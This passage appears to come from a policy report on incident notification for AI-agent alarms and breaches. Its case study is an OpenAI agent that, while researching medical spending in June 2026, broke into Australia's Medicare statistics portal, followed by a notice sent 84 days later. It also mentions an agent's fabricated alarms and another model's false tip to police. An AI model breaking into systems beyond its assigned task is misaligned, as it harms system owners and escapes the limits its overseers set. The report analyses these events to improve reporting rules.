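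An operator that waits too long after an agent reports an incident may be held to have known about it because of the report. The agent's wording could make this worse. If the operator does nothing for two days after receiving an alarm with the subject line "confirmed breach", it will have to explain the delay, even if the agent had confirmed only that a log entry existed. Agents should label an incident "suspected" in their alarms until it meets the operator's standard for confirmation.

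It would be a mistake to go further and tell the agent to tone down its alarms for legal reasons. Analysts might then overlook a real attack, and the instruction would be damaging evidence if a regulator found it. The operator can reduce both risks by having someone read serious alarms at once. If an analyst had read the Saturday alarm at 02:15 and taken the same six hours to check it, she would have confirmed it by 08:15, almost 18 hours before the earliest possible NIS2 deadline.

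When a deadline is close and the evidence is still mixed, the operator can send the regulator a preliminary notice. In it, the operator should disclose that an AI agent raised the alarm, list the records a person has checked, and state what is still unknown. Someone at the operator must be available to approve the notice, even at weekends.

### Showing that the investigation was prompt

To show that it investigated promptly, a company will need records made at the time. The most useful is a timeline, which software can build from existing logs. It should show when the agent raised the alarm, when the page went out, when a person opened the report, what each check found, and when someone decided that an incident had occurred. If nothing happened for several hours, the timeline should include the reason.

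The operator should keep the agent's original report, even if the agent later corrects it, along with the agent's command log and the records cited in the report. Without them, nobody could later show that an alarm was fabricated or that a convincing report was based on one weak clue. The operator should also record which model and prompt the agent was using.

A company that claims its agent's alarms are usually false should also be able to show from its records how many alarms the agent raised in the previous month, how many were true and how quickly analysts read them. If analysts usually opened serious alarms within 20 minutes, the company would have to explain why one went unread for two days. It would also have to defend any policy of having no analysts work at weekends.

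The GDPR requires organisations to document every personal data breach, including those they needn't report, and to give reasons for a notice sent after 72 hours. An operator should keep similar notes on alarms it investigated and rejected. A short entry such as "accountant confirmed the login at 09:20; travel booking matches" would help show that the operator had a reason not to notify anyone.

### OpenAI's notice to Australia

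A dispute between OpenAI and Australia shows how much time can pass between knowing about an incident and reporting it. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent asked to research medical spending broke into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a government website with figures on health and drug spending. Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026) dates the break-in to 18 June, while Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) puts it at around 4 or 5 a.m. on 19 June, Australian eastern time. The dates differ only because it was still 18 June in the United States.

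OpenAI found the break-in while reviewing old activity after the attack on Hugging Face. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that OpenAI told the BBC it had learned of the breach in August. Documents tabled in Australia's parliament show that its security team had recorded the incident internally by 12 August, according to Information Age. Somebody may have known earlier, since the review covered billions of runs and software almost certainly did much of the first reading.

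OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on 10 September, 84 days after the breach and at least 29 days after learning of it. Anthropic took nine days to tell the Philadelphia police about its model's false tip. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said OpenAI took "way too long" and also objected to how it gave notice.

Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026) summarises OpenAI's explanation that it had wanted to finish investigating so that it could give the agencies a detailed account. The company now accepts that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. It apologised for the access and for its response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026) reports that OpenAI conceded to Australian lawmakers on 6 October that it had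 botched the handling.

Finishing the report before warning Services Australia was not worth the delay. The agency still had to check the report itself and did not confirm the vulnerability until 15 September, so the flaw had apparently stayed open for 34 days after OpenAI's security team documented it. A short warning in August, even a partly mistaken one, would have taken the agency a few days at most to check.

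The Australian side also had an unread report. OpenAI's email arrived at 2:42 a.m. on a Thursday in an inbox for tip-offs from the public. The agency's security team opened it at 2:12 p.m. on Friday, during a daily sweep, and began validating it on Monday. If a 72-hour deadline had applied, it would have expired on Sunday counting from the email's arrival, or on Monday afternoon counting from when staff opened it, both before the agency confirmed the flaw on Tuesday. Even then, according to Fortune, the government wasn't confident that it knew what the agent had done until OpenAI briefed officials on 22 September.

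Australia's data breach law probably did not require notice. It covers breaches "likely to result in serious harm to affected individuals", according to *Data breach notifications increase to all time high in 2025*, a statement by the country's privacy regulator, the OAIC. The government said the agent had accessed no personal information. The four laws compared above would have left a similar gap, because they generally require the organisation that suffers the incident to report it, not the one whose agent caused it.

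The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) considers the attack on Hugging Face reportable under the act but warns that future incidents may not be. Elsewhere, *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) points out, companies largely decide for themselves how, when and what to report. OpenAI has since begun notifying organisations when it finds a potential effect on their systems. It told the Associated Press that such a notice doesn't mean there was a security incident (Huamani and Burke, 2026, *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites*). That caveat makes early notices easier to send but leaves more of the checking to the recipient.

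An official Australian inquiry, PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, found both the timing and the method of OpenAI's first notice inadequate. It recommends that the government consider requiring AI companies to report incidents within a fixed time. Such a law would need to define when a developer knows what its agent has done. If the time limit started only when the investigation ended, the developer could delay reporting by investigating for longer. Starting it whenever software flagged a suspicious run might flood the government with false alarms. Under the European test of reasonable certainty, with a 72-hour limit, OpenAI would probably have had to give notice by 15 August, 26 days before it sent the email.
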